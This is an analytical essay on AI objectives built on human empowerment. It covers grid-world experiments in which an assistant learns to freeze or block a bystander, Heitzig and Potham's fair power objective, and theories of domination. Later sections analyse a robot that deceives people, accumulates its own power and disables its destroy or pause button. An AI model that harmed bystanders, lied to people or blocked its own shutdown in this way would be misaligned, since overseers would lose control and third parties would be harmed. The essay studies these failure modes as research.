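This is a simple accounting argument, but it shows that the two people's goals don't have to conflict. It is enough for the assistant to repeatedly choose actions that help one person and hinder the other. A narrow passage that the assistant can block is a special case.

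The definition also wrongly counts a lasting loss several times, because at every step it compares the bystander's whole future under the two assistants. Suppose a bystander starts in a locked room, where the reference assistant would leave them with 0 bits for the whole episode. The trained assistant lets them out into a hall, where they have 1 bit at each of the next six steps. The reference assistant would open a second door for anyone in the hall, giving them 2 bits from the following step onwards, but the trained assistant never opens it.

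Under the definition, the bystander loses 5 bits when the assistant keeps the second door shut at the first step in the hall, 4 at the next, then 3, 2 and 1. With δ_B set at 3 bits, three of these choices are trade-offs, provided they also help the user, and the formula gives a loss of 9 bits. The bystander gains 6 bits from leaving the room, so the theorem's condition is met, yet the bystander is 6 bits better off than with the reference assistant. The theorem would hold if the definition valued each action as though the reference assistant took over immediately afterwards, because each loss would then count only once.

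### The experiments in Disempower-Grid

*Disempower-Grid* is a set of small grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant. Walls and boxes block the way, and only the assistant can move the boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest route to a goal square, score a point when they arrive and then get a new goal. Neither person's points depend on the other's. The set-up resembles the grid in which Du and colleagues had a robot free a trapped person, but adds a second person.

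The original study tested four sets of abilities in layouts designed by hand.

| What the assistant can do | What happened in the example layout |
|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | It helped the user less than an assistant that could also pull, but disempowered the bystander about as much |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | It pushed a box across the bystander's way out of a hallway and left it there |
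| Move any box from anywhere, with no body of its own | It disempowered the bystander although it couldn't stand in anyone's way |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps | It learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on |

The revised study used 400 computer-generated layouts on 5×5 grids, again with four levels of ability, and two objectives. Under *empowerment maximisation*, the assistant's reward at each step was the user's estimated empowerment, and it wasn't given either person's goal. Under *goal inference*, its reward depended on how likely the user was to reach their goal. Despite the name, this assistant was given the goal's location. Each assistant trained for 1.25 million steps, in episodes of 50 steps.

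Disempowerment occurred in 27 to 96 percent of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. The assistant that could freeze the bystander produced both extremes, 96 percent when it used goal inference and 27 percent when it maximised empowerment.

The gap probably comes from what each objective rewards. On a grid of 25 squares, a bystander is often in the user's way. An assistant rewarded for getting the user to a goal benefits whenever freezing the bystander keeps the route clear, and it is not penalised for doing so. An assistant that maximises empowerment benefits only if the freeze changes where the user could be a few steps later, and it may gain more by moving boxes.

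The choice of reference may also make the 27 percent look better than it is. A reference assistant that acts at random will sometimes freeze the bystander if it can, and a frozen person has no empowerment. A trained assistant that seldom froze anyone could therefore compare well with the reference even if it moved boxes into the bystander's way.

Yang and colleagues conclude that, with the right objective, a more capable assistant might help its user with less harm to others. But in the hand-designed example, an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment learned to freeze the bystander, and the more it did so, the more empowerment the user had.

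The percentages don't estimate how often assistants would disempower people in real homes or offices. The program that generated the layouts always started the user boxed in and placed the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest route. At the start, moving boxes could therefore help the user a lot, but it could also block the bystander's clear path.

### Blocking, freezing and leaving things undone

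In the hand-designed hallway, the assistant pushed a box aside to free the user, and the box then blocked the bystander's exit. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had moved out of the way. An assistant with a body can also block the way by standing in a passage that only one agent can use at a time. Freezing the bystander is more direct, because it takes away their ability to act while leaving the surroundings unchanged.

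Failing to act also did harm. The assistant in the hallway could have pulled the box back after the user was free, but it never did, because its reward didn't include the bystander's loss. An assistant that can only push may be unable to undo the damage.

Suppose a box already blocks the bystander when the assistant arrives, and the assistant ignores it. Whether this counts as disempowerment depends on the reference the assistant is compared with. It doesn't count if the reference is an assistant that does nothing, but it does if the reference is one that moves boxes at random, because that assistant would sometimes clear the hallway by luck.

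Philosophers disagree about omissions in much the same way. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) ask whether a robot that allows humanity to come to harm "by inaction", as Isaac Asimov's law puts it, has caused the harm or merely failed to provide a benefit. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) allow the lack of an action to be a cause, so someone who promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't may have caused harm. The answer also depends on the default level of well-being used for comparison.

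### Adding the bystander to the objective

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding the two people's empowerment with equal weight. They credit the idea, called joint empowerment, to van der Heiden and colleagues.

Empowerment maximisation had disempowered the bystander in 106 layouts. Switching to joint empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of them (p < 0.001) and made no significant difference in the other 48 percent. The bystander also scored more points, but the user scored significantly fewer than with an assistant that helped only the user. In the one layout shown in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

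The counts in an appendix to the original study don't match these percentages. The appendix lists 51 layouts in which the bystander's empowerment rose and 55 in which the assistant still disempowered them, which would make the success rate 48 percent. The two figures seem to have been swapped. The gains were modest. Where joint empowerment helped, the bystander had 2.08 percent more empowerment than with a random assistant. Where it didn't, the bystander had 0.59 percent less, a difference that was not significant.

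The 106 layouts came from 110 versions of a single hand-designed grid, not from the 400. The versions had the same walls, boxes and starting positions and differed only in where the goals and a key were. A person had to collect the key before a goal would count. The four versions left out were those in which the assistant didn't disempower the bystander. In all four, the goal was in the hallway, where it prevented the assistant from pushing the box across.

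Because the empowerment objective ignores goals, moving the goals around tests it only to a limited extent. The 106 results are closer to repeated trials of one situation than to independent tests. They show that the remedy works in a hallway like this one, but not how well it would work in the other kinds of layout that the revised study generated.

The label "disempowered" was also loose. For these layouts, it meant that the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell between the first five and the last five of the assistant's 250 rounds of training. Any fall counted, so the assistant could "still disempower" the bystander in 55 layouts even though the average effect was not significant.

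Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant may be better aligned with society's values if it accepts a lower reward for its user to protect bystanders, but they leave open whose interests it should serve. They also point out that the remedy would be hard to apply with many bystanders, because the assistant has to know what actions each of them could take.

### Choosing the reference

The bystander in the four-room house had 7 bits of empowerment over five steps with the trained assistant. This is a loss only if the bystander would have had more with the reference assistant chosen for comparison.

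| Reference assistant | Bystander's total with it | Measured disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Never locks a door | 10 bits | 3 bits |
| Tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to lock two rooms, and the bystander sees the result before choosing | 7.5 bits on average | 0.5 bits |
| Always locks two rooms | 5 bits | −2 bits |

With the last reference, the same assistant appears to have empowered the bystander.

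A random assistant has the advantage of favouring neither person. Yang and colleagues describe the reference both as a random assistant and as no assistant, but the two are different. A random assistant may obstruct people or free them by accident, and the more it can do, the more it will disturb them. This makes it difficult to compare disempowerment rates between assistants with different abilities, because the reference changes too.

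Researchers met this problem earlier when they tried to stop AI systems from causing side effects. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the system's reward according to how far the world has moved from a *baseline*, and the choice of baseline can create bad incentives of its own. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three:

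- **The starting state.** If the baseline is the world as the agent found it, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt because a customer is about to eat it.
- **Never having acted.** If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, the agent may undo its own good work. It rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break.
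- **Not having taken the last action.** If the baseline changes at each step, the agent has no reason to put the vase back. The calculation then has to simulate what happens afterwards, or it will miss delayed effects.

The third baseline avoids both of the other problems, but it can penalise an agent for opening a door even if the agent closes it before the wind does any damage. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) use this example in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* to argue that undoing one's own effects is sometimes desirable. They also point out that doing nothing isn't always safe. An AI system driving a car on a motorway will probably crash if it does nothing, so almost anything it did would look good by comparison. They regard the choice of a safe baseline for such tasks as an open problem.

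In medicine, the right comparison depends on the question. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a drug with a placebo, and a negligent decision with standard clinical practice. Beckers and colleagues imagine a patient who dies because an automated system missed a tumour that a human would probably have found. The family compares the death with what a human doctor would have achieved. The hospital replies that the death should be compared with what could have happened under the policy of using the system, because the system is more accurate overall. Beckers and colleagues see making this disagreement explicit as a strength of their definition.

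A team could similarly compare the scheduling assistant with no assistant, a competent human secretary or a fair system for sharing the rooms. The last two are more demanding baselines than a random assistant, and they require a view about what the team is owed, which a measure of lost control can't supply.

Even with an agreed reference, bystander disempowerment can hide losses because it is a difference between two averages. Richens and colleagues illustrate this problem with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both leave 80 percent alive, but only the second kills people who would have survived without treatment, and they make up 10 percent of all patients. Richens and colleagues therefore compare outcomes case by case and count losses separately from gains.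 Bystander disempowerment lets gains cancel losses, so an assistant that reduced a bystander's empowerment by 1 bit on half of all days and raised it by 1 bit on the others would score zero.

### Three steps ahead, with everyone moving at random

Yang and colleagues define empowerment by how everyone actually behaves, but their program estimates a different quantity, based on mostly random movement. For each action the bystander could take, it simulates the next three steps many times. After that first action the bystander moves at random, and everyone else, including the assistant, moves at random throughout. The program then calculates how much information the first action carries about the square where the bystander ends up.

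This can produce much lower values than the definition does. Suppose someone in a long corridor steps left or right at random. Over three steps, their actions carry 1.81 bits of information about where they finish, but the first step alone carries only 0.31 bits because the two random steps after it obscure its effect. The program may still rank situations sensibly, since a boxed-in person scores low under either calculation.

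Treating the assistant as random matters more. An estimate that assumed random behaviour from the machine that wheeled a person around the four-room house would miss much of the person's loss of control. It would reflect what the machine had already done to the surroundings, but not what it was about to do. Yang and colleagues criticise older measures of side effects for ignoring who controls the outcome, but their own estimate partly shares this weakness.

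The short horizon also leaves distant losses out of the estimate. A blocked exit five steps away does not change the estimate until the bystander comes closer. Adding up the values over a whole episode helps only if the bystander goes near the exit.

The bystanders in these experiments replan their route around a box but never learn from what the assistant does. Yang and colleagues chose this to show that disempowerment can arise even in a simple setting, and they acknowledge that real people may adapt. An office worker might complain about the meeting rooms or book them earlier, and so recover some control that was measured as lost in the experiment. Adapting could also hide a loss. A bystander who learned to stay out of the hallway would spend more time in open areas, where their empowerment is high, and would appear less disempowered even though they had given up using the hallway.

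## An AI objective that adds up the power of many people

Yang and colleagues tried to protect bystanders by adding two people's empowerment together, so a bit of empowerment counts the same whoever has it. This sum can favor taking a person's last remaining choice to give more to someone who already has hundreds. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed an objective for AI systems that gives the most weight to the people with the least power. In August 2026 they published a new version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which derives most of its formulas from axioms, or conditions they think a good measure should satisfy.

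The AI, called a robot in the paper, starts with a list of goals that people might have and doesn't try to find out what anyone wants. It also has a model of how a person would pursue each goal and a model of how the world responds. It uses all three to calculate a person's chance of attaining each goal, the person's power across all the goals, and the power of everyone together, now and later. It favours actions that raise this combined power.

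### From one goal to one person's power

A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which a person is in the kitchen. The person's *capability* for that goal, C, is 1 if they have attained it and 0 if everything has ended without it. Otherwise it depends on what may happen next:

C(state) = γ × average of C(next state)

The average is calculated assuming that the person pursues the goal, the robot follows its actual policy and everyone else pursues their own goals. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the person's capability is 0.9 for a room they are sure to reach in one step. If they have only one attempt at entering the room and a 50% chance of success, their capability is 0.45.

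Under the axioms, capability depends only on the probabilities of what happens, so a right to enter the kitchen adds nothing if the person can't get in. An independence condition from decision theory rules out judging a situation only by its best or worst possible result. These axioms don't settle the exact formula, and Heitzig and Potham admit in the 2026 paper that multiplying by γ is a pragmatic choice of the simplest one.

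*Individual power* combines a person's capabilities for all their possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

If delays are ignored, a person who can be sure of attaining any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power. Someone who can move freely among four rooms therefore has 2 bits, the same value that empowerment gives. A neutrality axiom prevents the robot from counting some goals for more than others. Adding a goal that the person can't reach must not change their power, which rules out averaging over the goals, because the unreachable goal would lower the average. A delay that affects all goals equally must not change which of two situations gives the person more power, and this condition leads to the exponent ζ. Power over two unrelated matters must add up, which leads to the logarithm.

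A further axiom favours reliability and requires ζ to be greater than 1. Suppose a person can choose between two coin tosses, each of which decides between two different outcomes. They have a 50% chance of getting whichever of the four outcomes they want. With ζ at 1, they have log₂(4 × ½) = 1 bit, the same as someone choosing between two certain outcomes. With ζ at 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham recommend, they have log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

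One argument for setting ζ at 2 is that full control and no control then give opposite values of individual power. A person whom a machine wheels into one of four rooms at random has zero empowerment, but their individual power is log₂(4 × 1/16) = −2 bits, compared with 2 bits if they had full control. This symmetry holds only if the person's present situation fulfils none of their possible goals. The 2026 paper elsewhere requires every state to fulfil at least one goal, which keeps individual power from falling below zero, so the argument doesn't carry over to the full measure.

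### From one person to everyone

The total for a group of people is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

where the sum runs over the people and ξ sets how strongly the measure favours the weak. For two people with 3 bits and 1 bit, and ξ at 1, the sum is 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625 and the total is 0.68. If they have 2 bits each, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 and the total is 1.

| Two people's powers | Plain sum | Total P with ξ = 1 |
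|---|---|---|
| 3 bits and 1 bit | 4 | 0.68 |
| 2 bits and 2 bits | 4 | 1 |
| 1 bit and 1 bit | 2 | 0 |
| 0 bits and 100 bits | 100 | just below 0 |

When ξ is 1, the total cannot exceed the power of the weakest person. The last two rows show that taking away a person's last binary choice lowers the total even if the other person's power rises from 1 bit to 100.

Heitzig and Potham prove a more general result. If one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to k others who start with 1 bit each can make up for it, as long as

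k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

The loss raises that person's term in the sum from 2^(−ξ) to 1. Another person's gain can lower their own term only from 2^(−ξ) to nearly zero, so a small group's gains can't offset the loss. This holds for one other person when ξ is 1 and for up to seven when ξ is 3.

A plain sum gives no such protection. In the earlier example, the sum let another person's gain from 128 rooms to 256 make up for the loss of someone's last choice, whereas P falls from 0.98 to just below zero. When people have many options, P lets a small gain for one person make up for another's loss. With ξ at 1, taking one option from a person with 100 is acceptable if another person with 100 gets two more, or if a person with 200 gets five more.

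Two of the axioms exclude the plain sum. The first requires that adding an all-powerful person leave the total unchanged, whereas a plain sum would become infinite. The second requires the total to rise when power passes from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their order. Delay invariance already limits the formula to three kinds: the plain sum, one that favours the strong and one that favours the weak. The second axiom leaves only the kind that favours the weak. A different axiom, that no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to an equally powerful one, would have the same effect. The total depends only on individuals' power, so it leaves out what people can achieve only as a group, such as passing a law by majority vote.

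### Time, risk and the choice of action

The robot has to compare whole futures, some of them uncertain. Its long-term score is

L = −log₂ of the average of [Σ γᵣ^t × 2^(−η × P(t))]^ρ

where t counts the steps from now, γᵣ is the robot's discount factor and the average runs over the possible futures. The parameter η penalises power that varies over time, and ρ penalises uncertainty. With both at 1, and ignoring discounting, a future in which P is 1 at each of two steps scores 0, while one in which P is 2 and then 0 scores −0.32. For a single step, a certain P of 2 scores 2, and a coin toss between 1 and 3 scores 1.68.

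The axioms require the objective to penalise inequality between people. For time and risk, they allow formulas that penalise, ignore or reward unevenness, and Heitzig and Potham choose to penalise it because of the incentives this gives the robot. The robot can calculate its score one step at a time only when ρ is 1, which is a practical reason to choose that value.

Every extra step adds a positive number inside the logarithm, however powerful people are at that step, so a future that stops would score higher than the same future continued. To avoid rewarding the end of humanity, a designer would have to model it as a lasting state in which people have no power, rather than as the end of the calculation.

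The robot chooses each action with probability proportional to 2^(β × Q), where Q is the score it expects to follow from the action, so it doesn't always take the action with the highest expected score. With β at 5, an action that is 1 bit better is 32 times as likely to be chosen. Heitzig and Potham call this *soft maximisation*. They expect their formulas to miss some aspects of power, which an AI could damage badly if it pushed the score as high as possible. They also mention using the measure as a limit on an ordinary assistant, which could help its user in any way that wasn't expected to lower people's total power in the long run. That would address the bystander problem directly, though at times every available action might break the limit.

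### Menus, confirmation and commitments

A robot that maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's robot stops adding options when the person makes too many mistakes in choosing among them. Its ideal menu has about

k = (e^b − 1) / (ζ − 1)

options, where b describes how reliably the person chooses. The following figures are for a person who picks the wrong one of two options about 5 percent of the time (b = 3), with ζ at 2.

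| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the one they want | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits |

The robot would offer 19 options, and the person would pick the wrong one almost half the time. This is better than offering 100, but few people would find 19 manageable. A higher ζ would shorten the menu, to about five options at ζ = 5.

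The possibility of mistakes also gives the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. In the model, a person wants either A or B and gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. The robot decides beforehand how many matching answers in a row it needs, and if two answers differ, the person starts again. Asking for one confirmation after the first answer lowers the robot's error rate from 10 percent to about 1 percent, because the person has to make the same mistake twice. Each extra question takes time, which reduces capability through the discount factor. With that factor at 0.99, the person's power is 0.67 bits without confirmation, 0.89 with one and 0.88 with two, so the robot asks for one.

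The 2025 version gave two confirmations for the same figures, because its formula left out the time taken by the final, successful round. Under both formulas, the robot asks a more patient person more questions. With a discount factor of 0.9999, for example, the newer formula gives three confirmations. The calculation also assumes that the robot's objective counts only the person's present power. If it counted later power too, the robot would have a reason to ask more often, because the person keeps the choice until the robot acts. Heitzig and Potham reply that the robot would eventually obey, since a choice it never carried out would give the person no capability.

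The robot would also commit in advance to how it will respond. Suppose it can do task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. If the robot simply does A, the person has 0 bits. If it commits to doing A for the first button and B for the second, a rational person has 1 bit. If it plans this but doesn't tell the person, they press at random and get what they want half the time, which gives log₂(2 × ¼) = −1 bit, worse than having no choice. Empowerment would be 1 bit with or without the announcement, because the buttons control the robot equally well.

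The argument depends on what people believe. In the 2025 version, the robot assumes that people expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption to encourage commitments, not for realism. The newer version allows less pessimistic beliefs and proves that a robot facing one perfectly rational person can do no better than commit to the policy it would have followed anyway. Both versions assume that the robot can't break its commitments. If it could, the person's power would be at the robot's discretion.

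Real robots can't fully explain a complicated policy, so Heitzig and Potham also consider a robot with a few buttons to label. The robot could sort a person's possible goals into one group per button. It would then find the best policy for each group, move each goal to the group whose policy serves it best, and repeat these two steps until the groups stop changing.

### Dividing resources

When the robot divides money between two people whose power rises in proportion to their shares, it gives them equal amounts. Under a plain sum, an equal division would score the same as giving one person everything. The robot also divides the money equally when extra money adds less and less power, and in a more detailed model where each unit of money buys control over one yes-or-no feature of the world.

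The result changes if doubling a person's share more than doubles the power it gives them. Suppose the robot has one unit to divide between two people, and a share m gives m² bits of power. Equal shares would give each person only a quarter of a bit, so with ξ at 1 the robot gives everything to one person, who gets 1 bit while the other gets none. With ξ at 4 it would divide the unit equally again. In a variant where very small shares are especially harmful, the robot gives one person about 14 percent and the other the rest. Equal treatment thus depends on both how resources turn into power and how averse the robot is to inequality.

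### A robot with a key

The 2025 version includes one learning experiment, on a small grid with a robot and one simulated person. A locked door separated the person from part of the grid, and only the robot could fetch the key. The program first learned how the person would try to reach each open square. It then trained the robot to increase the person's power over all those squares, without telling the robot which one the person wanted. Heitzig and Potham set ζ at 2, ξ at 1, η at 1.1 and β at 5.

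In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Moving away matters because Yang and colleagues' assistants often blocked someone's path. But the grid had only one person on it, so the experiment couldn't test how the robot divides power between people, which is the main novelty of the objective. It also didn't compare the robot with one that maximised empowerment, which might well have unlocked the door too. The 2026 paper adds no learning experiments and leaves larger tests to later work.

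### How much protection the weakest get

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme. They defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea in social choice theory that everyone should have some choices that others can't override. But the protection weakens as the population grows. With ξ at 1, no gain to one other person can justify taking someone's last bit. If 100 others start with 1 bit each, though, a gain of about 0.015 bits for each of them is enough to justify it. Extending the guarantee to 8 billion others would require ξ to be about 33.

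Such a high value can also weaken the robot's incentive to help people who are already better off than others. Suppose one person is stuck at 0 bits whatever the robot does, and the robot can raise a second person from 1 bit to 5. Helping raises the total by 0.54 bits with ξ at 1, but by only 0.0014 bits with ξ at 10. In the second case, a robot that looks one step ahead, with β at 5, would be hardly more likely to help the second person than to do nothing. A designer could raise β as well, but that would give up some of the caution that soft maximisation is meant to provide.

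The total also depends on who is counted. Two people with 2 bits each have a total of 1. Adding a third person with 2 bits lowers it to 0.42, and removing one of the original two raises it to 2. Every additional person with finite power, however great, lowers the total, so the robot scores better if its model overlooks someone, especially someone weak. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties over population ethics and over who counts as human, like those in welfare theory. The comparison is fair, but their formula favours smaller populations, and anyone using it for decisions that affect births or deaths would first have to correct that bias.

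### Errors in the model of people

The robot can also gain by overestimating people. Suppose it believes the person with the menu is much more reliable than they are, with b at 5 instead of 3. It offers 147 options and calculates that the person has 5.2 bits. The person actually picks the right option only 12 percent of the time and has 1.1 bits, less than half of what the correct menu would give them.

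Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of this kind, which would be a form of wishful thinking. They call for independent attempts to find failures in the approach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, add that a robot rewarded for people's capabilities could manipulate the list of goals it uses to measure them. They do not claim that individual power, or either of the two information measures they compare it with, is a safe objective by itself.

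An appendix to the 2026 paper suggests removing the separate list of possible goals and treating every state as a possible goal. That leaves less for a robot to manipulate, but the measured power would depend on how finely the robot's model divides the world into states. If the model treated 99 identical cupboards as 99 different states, the measured power of someone locked among them could still be high.

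### Deceiving people to empower them

The robot may have a reason to give people false beliefs about each other. Heitzig and Potham describe two people who can each cooperate or defect, with the following chances of reaching their goals.

| What they do | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 1/3 | 1 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
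| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each person does better by cooperating if they expect the other to defect. When both have correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other defects, but if the robot convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate. This deception raises their total power by about 1.5 bits when ζ = 2 and ξ = 1.

Heitzig and Potham reply that the robot would manipulate beliefs only when this increased total power, so it isn't clear that the behaviour is undesirable. This assumes that total power captures everything that matters about the deception. In the example, being able to rely on what the robot says matters only through its effect on the two goals. Heitzig and Potham also propose a more practical remedy, which is to penalise any difference between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts. The penalty would discourage the robot from lying about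 other people's behaviour, but not about other things.

### When people want to give up power

People sometimes want to commit to something that reduces their options. In an online discussion of empowerment as an aim for AI, Zhao gave the examples of tourists on a deep-sea submarine trip and protesters who volunteer to be tied to a tree. A robot that protected people's future power might obstruct both groups.

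Heitzig and Potham analyse an extreme case, in which the robot can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill gives the person one more option, but taking it removes almost all the others. For a person with 100 attainable goals and a robot with a discount factor of 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the person's chance of taking it at each step is less than about one in a million. Most people would approve of withholding the pill, but the calculation leaves out the person's reasons for wanting it, and the same reasoning would apply to any choice that permanently closed off many others.

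### The robot's own power

The robot may also gain more power than the people it serves. In another example, it opens a series of boxes of switches, and each switch controls some part of the world. A person can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot hands those over and keeps the rest, because handing over switches the person can't use would delay opening the next box. If each box has ten switches and the person can read the labels on four, after five boxes the person has 20 switches and the robot has 30.

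The robot wouldn't normally use its switches, since it doesn't know how the person would want them set, but it would use them if it had to in order to open the next box. If some switches could destroy the world, a robot that allowed for its own occasional bad choices would eventually stop opening boxes.

Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this kind of power-seeking is a problem if people's power grows too. They set out to manage the balance of power between people and AI, but their formulas don't include the robot's own power. A person's total rises with every box, even though the robot also gains more ways to overrule that person. The total also includes what people can do only with the robot's help. For this reason, the robot disables its own destroy button in most versions of another example.

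## A robot that disables its own destroy button: power held at an AI's discretion

If an AI helps people do more, switching it off leaves them able to do less. An AI designed to protect people's power may therefore have a reason to stop them from switching it off. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham consider one person and one robot, which has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. They conclude that the robot will usually leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button.

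### The two buttons

The person has y bits of power while the robot is active, and a smaller amount, x, while it is paused or after it is gone. Each working button adds 1 bit, because it gives the person one more yes-or-no choice. If the buttons work, then at each step the person chooses to have the robot paused with probability p and destroys it with probability q. A pause can end at the next step, but destruction is permanent.

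Suppose the person can bring about any of eight outcomes with the robot's help and either of two without it, so y is log₂ 8 = 3 bits and x is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The table shows how the objective ranks the robot's choices when ξ, η and ρ are all 1 and the robot's discount factor γ is 0.99. Each entry is the constant level of power, in bits, that would give the same long-term score.

| Chance of pausing per step | Chance of destroying per step | Neither button works | Only pause works | Both work |
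|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.00 | 3.62 | 1.89 |
| 10% | 0.05% | 3.00 | 3.62 | 4.01 |
| 40% | 1% | 3.00 | 2.87 | 1.82 |

In the first row, a working pause button gives the person 4 bits for 90 percent of the time and 2 bits for the rest, which is better than a steady 3 bits. Adding the destroy button would give them 5 bits while the robot was active, but on average they would press it after 100 steps and then have 1 bit permanently. The robot therefore disables only the destroy button. In the second row, the person hardly ever destroys the robot, so it leaves both buttons working. In the third row, the person would pause the robot so often that it disables both.

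With these settings, the robot prefers a working pause button to none if

γ × p < 1 / (2^(y − x) − 1)

In the example, this lets the person pause the robot up to about a third of the time. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more useful. If its help adds 10 bits, it disables the pause button unless p is below about 1 in 1,000. Heitzig and Potham give a higher limit, about 1 in 11, for a person who has 100 bits of power with the robot and 90 without it. But their proof weights power as y^(−ξη), whereas the objective they define implies 2^(−ξηy). Under that objective, a very helpful robot would allow pausing only if people almost never did it.

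The robot thus doesn't disable the buttons it expects people to leave alone. In the model, the chance that people press a button doesn't depend on whether the robot is working properly. But people want a destroy button mainly in case a robot turns out to be harmful or less useful than it calculates. If they distrusted the robot, they would be more likely to press the button, and a robot that predicted this would have more reason to disable the button.

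### Power at discretion and robust control

Heitzig and Potham measure what the person can do while the robot follows its expected policy. A worst-case measure would instead ask how much power the person keeps whatever the robot does:

expected power = the person's power under the AI's expected policy

robust control = the minimum of the person's power over all policies open to the AI

The difference between them is *power at discretion*, which the person has only as long as the AI chooses to help and not to interfere. If the worst the robot can do is stop helping, the person with eight outcomes has 1 bit of robust control and 2 bits at the robot's discretion. If the robot can also lock the person in a room, the person has no robust control, and all 3 bits are at the robot's discretion.

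A destroy button that the robot can't disable protects against the second case. A person the robot has locked in can destroy it and get their two outcomes back, so apart from a short delay they have 1 bit of robust control. When the robot can't disable either button, the person in the table's first row has an expected power equivalent to 1.89 bits. Letting the robot disable the buttons raises expected power to 3.62 bits but reduces robust control from 1 bit to zero. The UN steering rule protects drivers in the same way as a button the robot can't disable, because they can override the software by force.

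The minimum also assumes that the person knows which policy the AI has adopted. If a machine might swap the commands for left and right, the person has 1 bit of empowerment either way. But a person who doesn't know whether the commands are swapped has no command that guarantees the machine will go left. A stricter measure would count only the outcomes a person can guarantee without knowing what the AI will do.

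### The kindly master

Political philosophers have a much older account of power that someone else could withdraw. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces it to the Romans, who called a slave's dependence on a master's will *dominatio*. A slave was unfree no matter how much the master allowed. Philosophers who have revived this idea call it the *republican* conception of freedom.

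Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes three conditions that Pettit set out in 1996. One party dominates another to the extent that

1. it has the capacity to interfere,
2. it can do so with impunity and at will, and
3. the interference affects certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

None of the conditions requires actual interference. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never gives an order but could at any moment.

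In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit develops this view from two earlier ones. Thomas Hobbes held that people are free if nothing stops them from doing what they want. But then a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Isaiah Berlin avoided this problem by comparing options to doors and requiring every door to be open, including those a person doesn't want to use. Pettit adds that there must also be no doorkeeper who could shut one. If there is, the person gets through only because the doorkeeper lets them, and the doorkeeper has what Pettit calls standby control.

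A worst-case minimum treats each policy as either open to the AI or not, but Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree that depends partly on how difficult or dangerous it would be to interfere. An AI that had to defeat several independent safeguards to lock a door would therefore dominate people less than one that could lock it with a single command.

Hamilton applies the idea to the algorithms behind online advertising and social media. Someone shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window because advertisements on other devices might otherwise spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered, but the shopper has changed their behaviour. Hamilton argues that people have little means of holding the algorithms, or the companies behind them, to account. This suggests that the policies "open to" an AI should include any that its developer could install, since an update could remove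 an assistant's ability to help even if the assistant itself would never withdraw its help.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, extends the argument to a superintelligent AI that cares about people. Such an AI would be like a kind pet owner. In his view, people would still depend on its goodwill even if it were certain never to want to harm them, and they would stay free only if its design made it impossible for it to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and adds that locking in its motives could also lock in its mistakes about people's interests.

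Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that the same reasoning would give people a reason to hope that God doesn't exist. A perfectly good God could also interfere at will, and nobody could remove God from power. Anyone who would welcome such a God has to reject one of Sparrow's premises. The comparison works better against the claim that domination is always bad than against the claim that a friendly AI would dominate people.

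### If the master is unlikely to interfere

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer question whether an account of freedom needs a separate concept of domination. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) describes their "pure negative" view, that people are unfree only to the extent that others prevent them from acting. A master's power still matters on this view because it makes prevention more likely and can rule out combinations of actions, such as insulting the master and then going to market unpunished. But if the chance of interference is close to zero, the loss of freedom is too.

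If the robot has a 1 percent chance of withdrawing its help, the person has 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98 bits of empowerment on average. On Carter and Kramer's view, a measure of freedom should be close to this figure. A republican would object that 2 of the person's 3 bits still depend on the robot's will.

Pettit replies that it matters why interference is unlikely. If only the probability counted, slaves could make themselves freer by flattering their masters, much as Hobbes's prisoner could by learning to like prison. Flattery makes interference less likely, but the slave's choices still depend on what the master wants. A law that punishes masters for interfering also makes it less likely, but the law's protection doesn't depend on their goodwill.

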